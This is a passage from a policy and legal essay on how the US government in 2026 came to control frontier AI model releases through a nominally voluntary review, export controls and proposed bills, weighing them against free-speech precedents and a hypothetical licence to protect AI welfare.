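The federal government has begun to control which AI models companies may release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The order instead set up a voluntary review before release. The review lasts 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to the LessWrong post *Trump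 signs executive order for AI testing*.

The word "voluntary" soon became hard to believe. Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that on 12 June the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this should not become "the long-term default".

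*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and that the company's models returned on 1 July. It calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration declined to publish its framework for reviewing models, which it reportedly finished in early August.

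The parallel with *Bernstein* is close because in both cases officials used export rules to stop people from distributing software and gave themselves very wide discretion. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes that discretion as typical of how the administration governs. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel over military uses of its models. If a court decided that releasing a model is speech, unpublished criteria would be very hard to defend under *Freedman*, or even under the less strict rules for park permits. Calling the process voluntary might not make it constitutional either. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated a state commission's "advisory" notices to book distributors as censorship, because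 the distributors knew what might happen if they ignored the notices.

Congress may give approval requirements a firmer legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

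Like the licence that ControlAI wants, these controls are about security. The June order targets cyberattacks and other threats to the nation, and the bills target models that endanger people. A miserable but harmless model could pass every check. The controls also apply mainly to release, not to creation. They are therefore precedents for requiring official permission, but not for requiring it to protect the mind itself.

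Security licences may also be more exposed to a free speech challenge than a welfare licence would be. A security reviewer has to check what a model will tell people, such as how to break into a network or make a weapon, and Barthold would call a refusal on those grounds censorship. Welfare reviews are mostly about what the mind will undergo.
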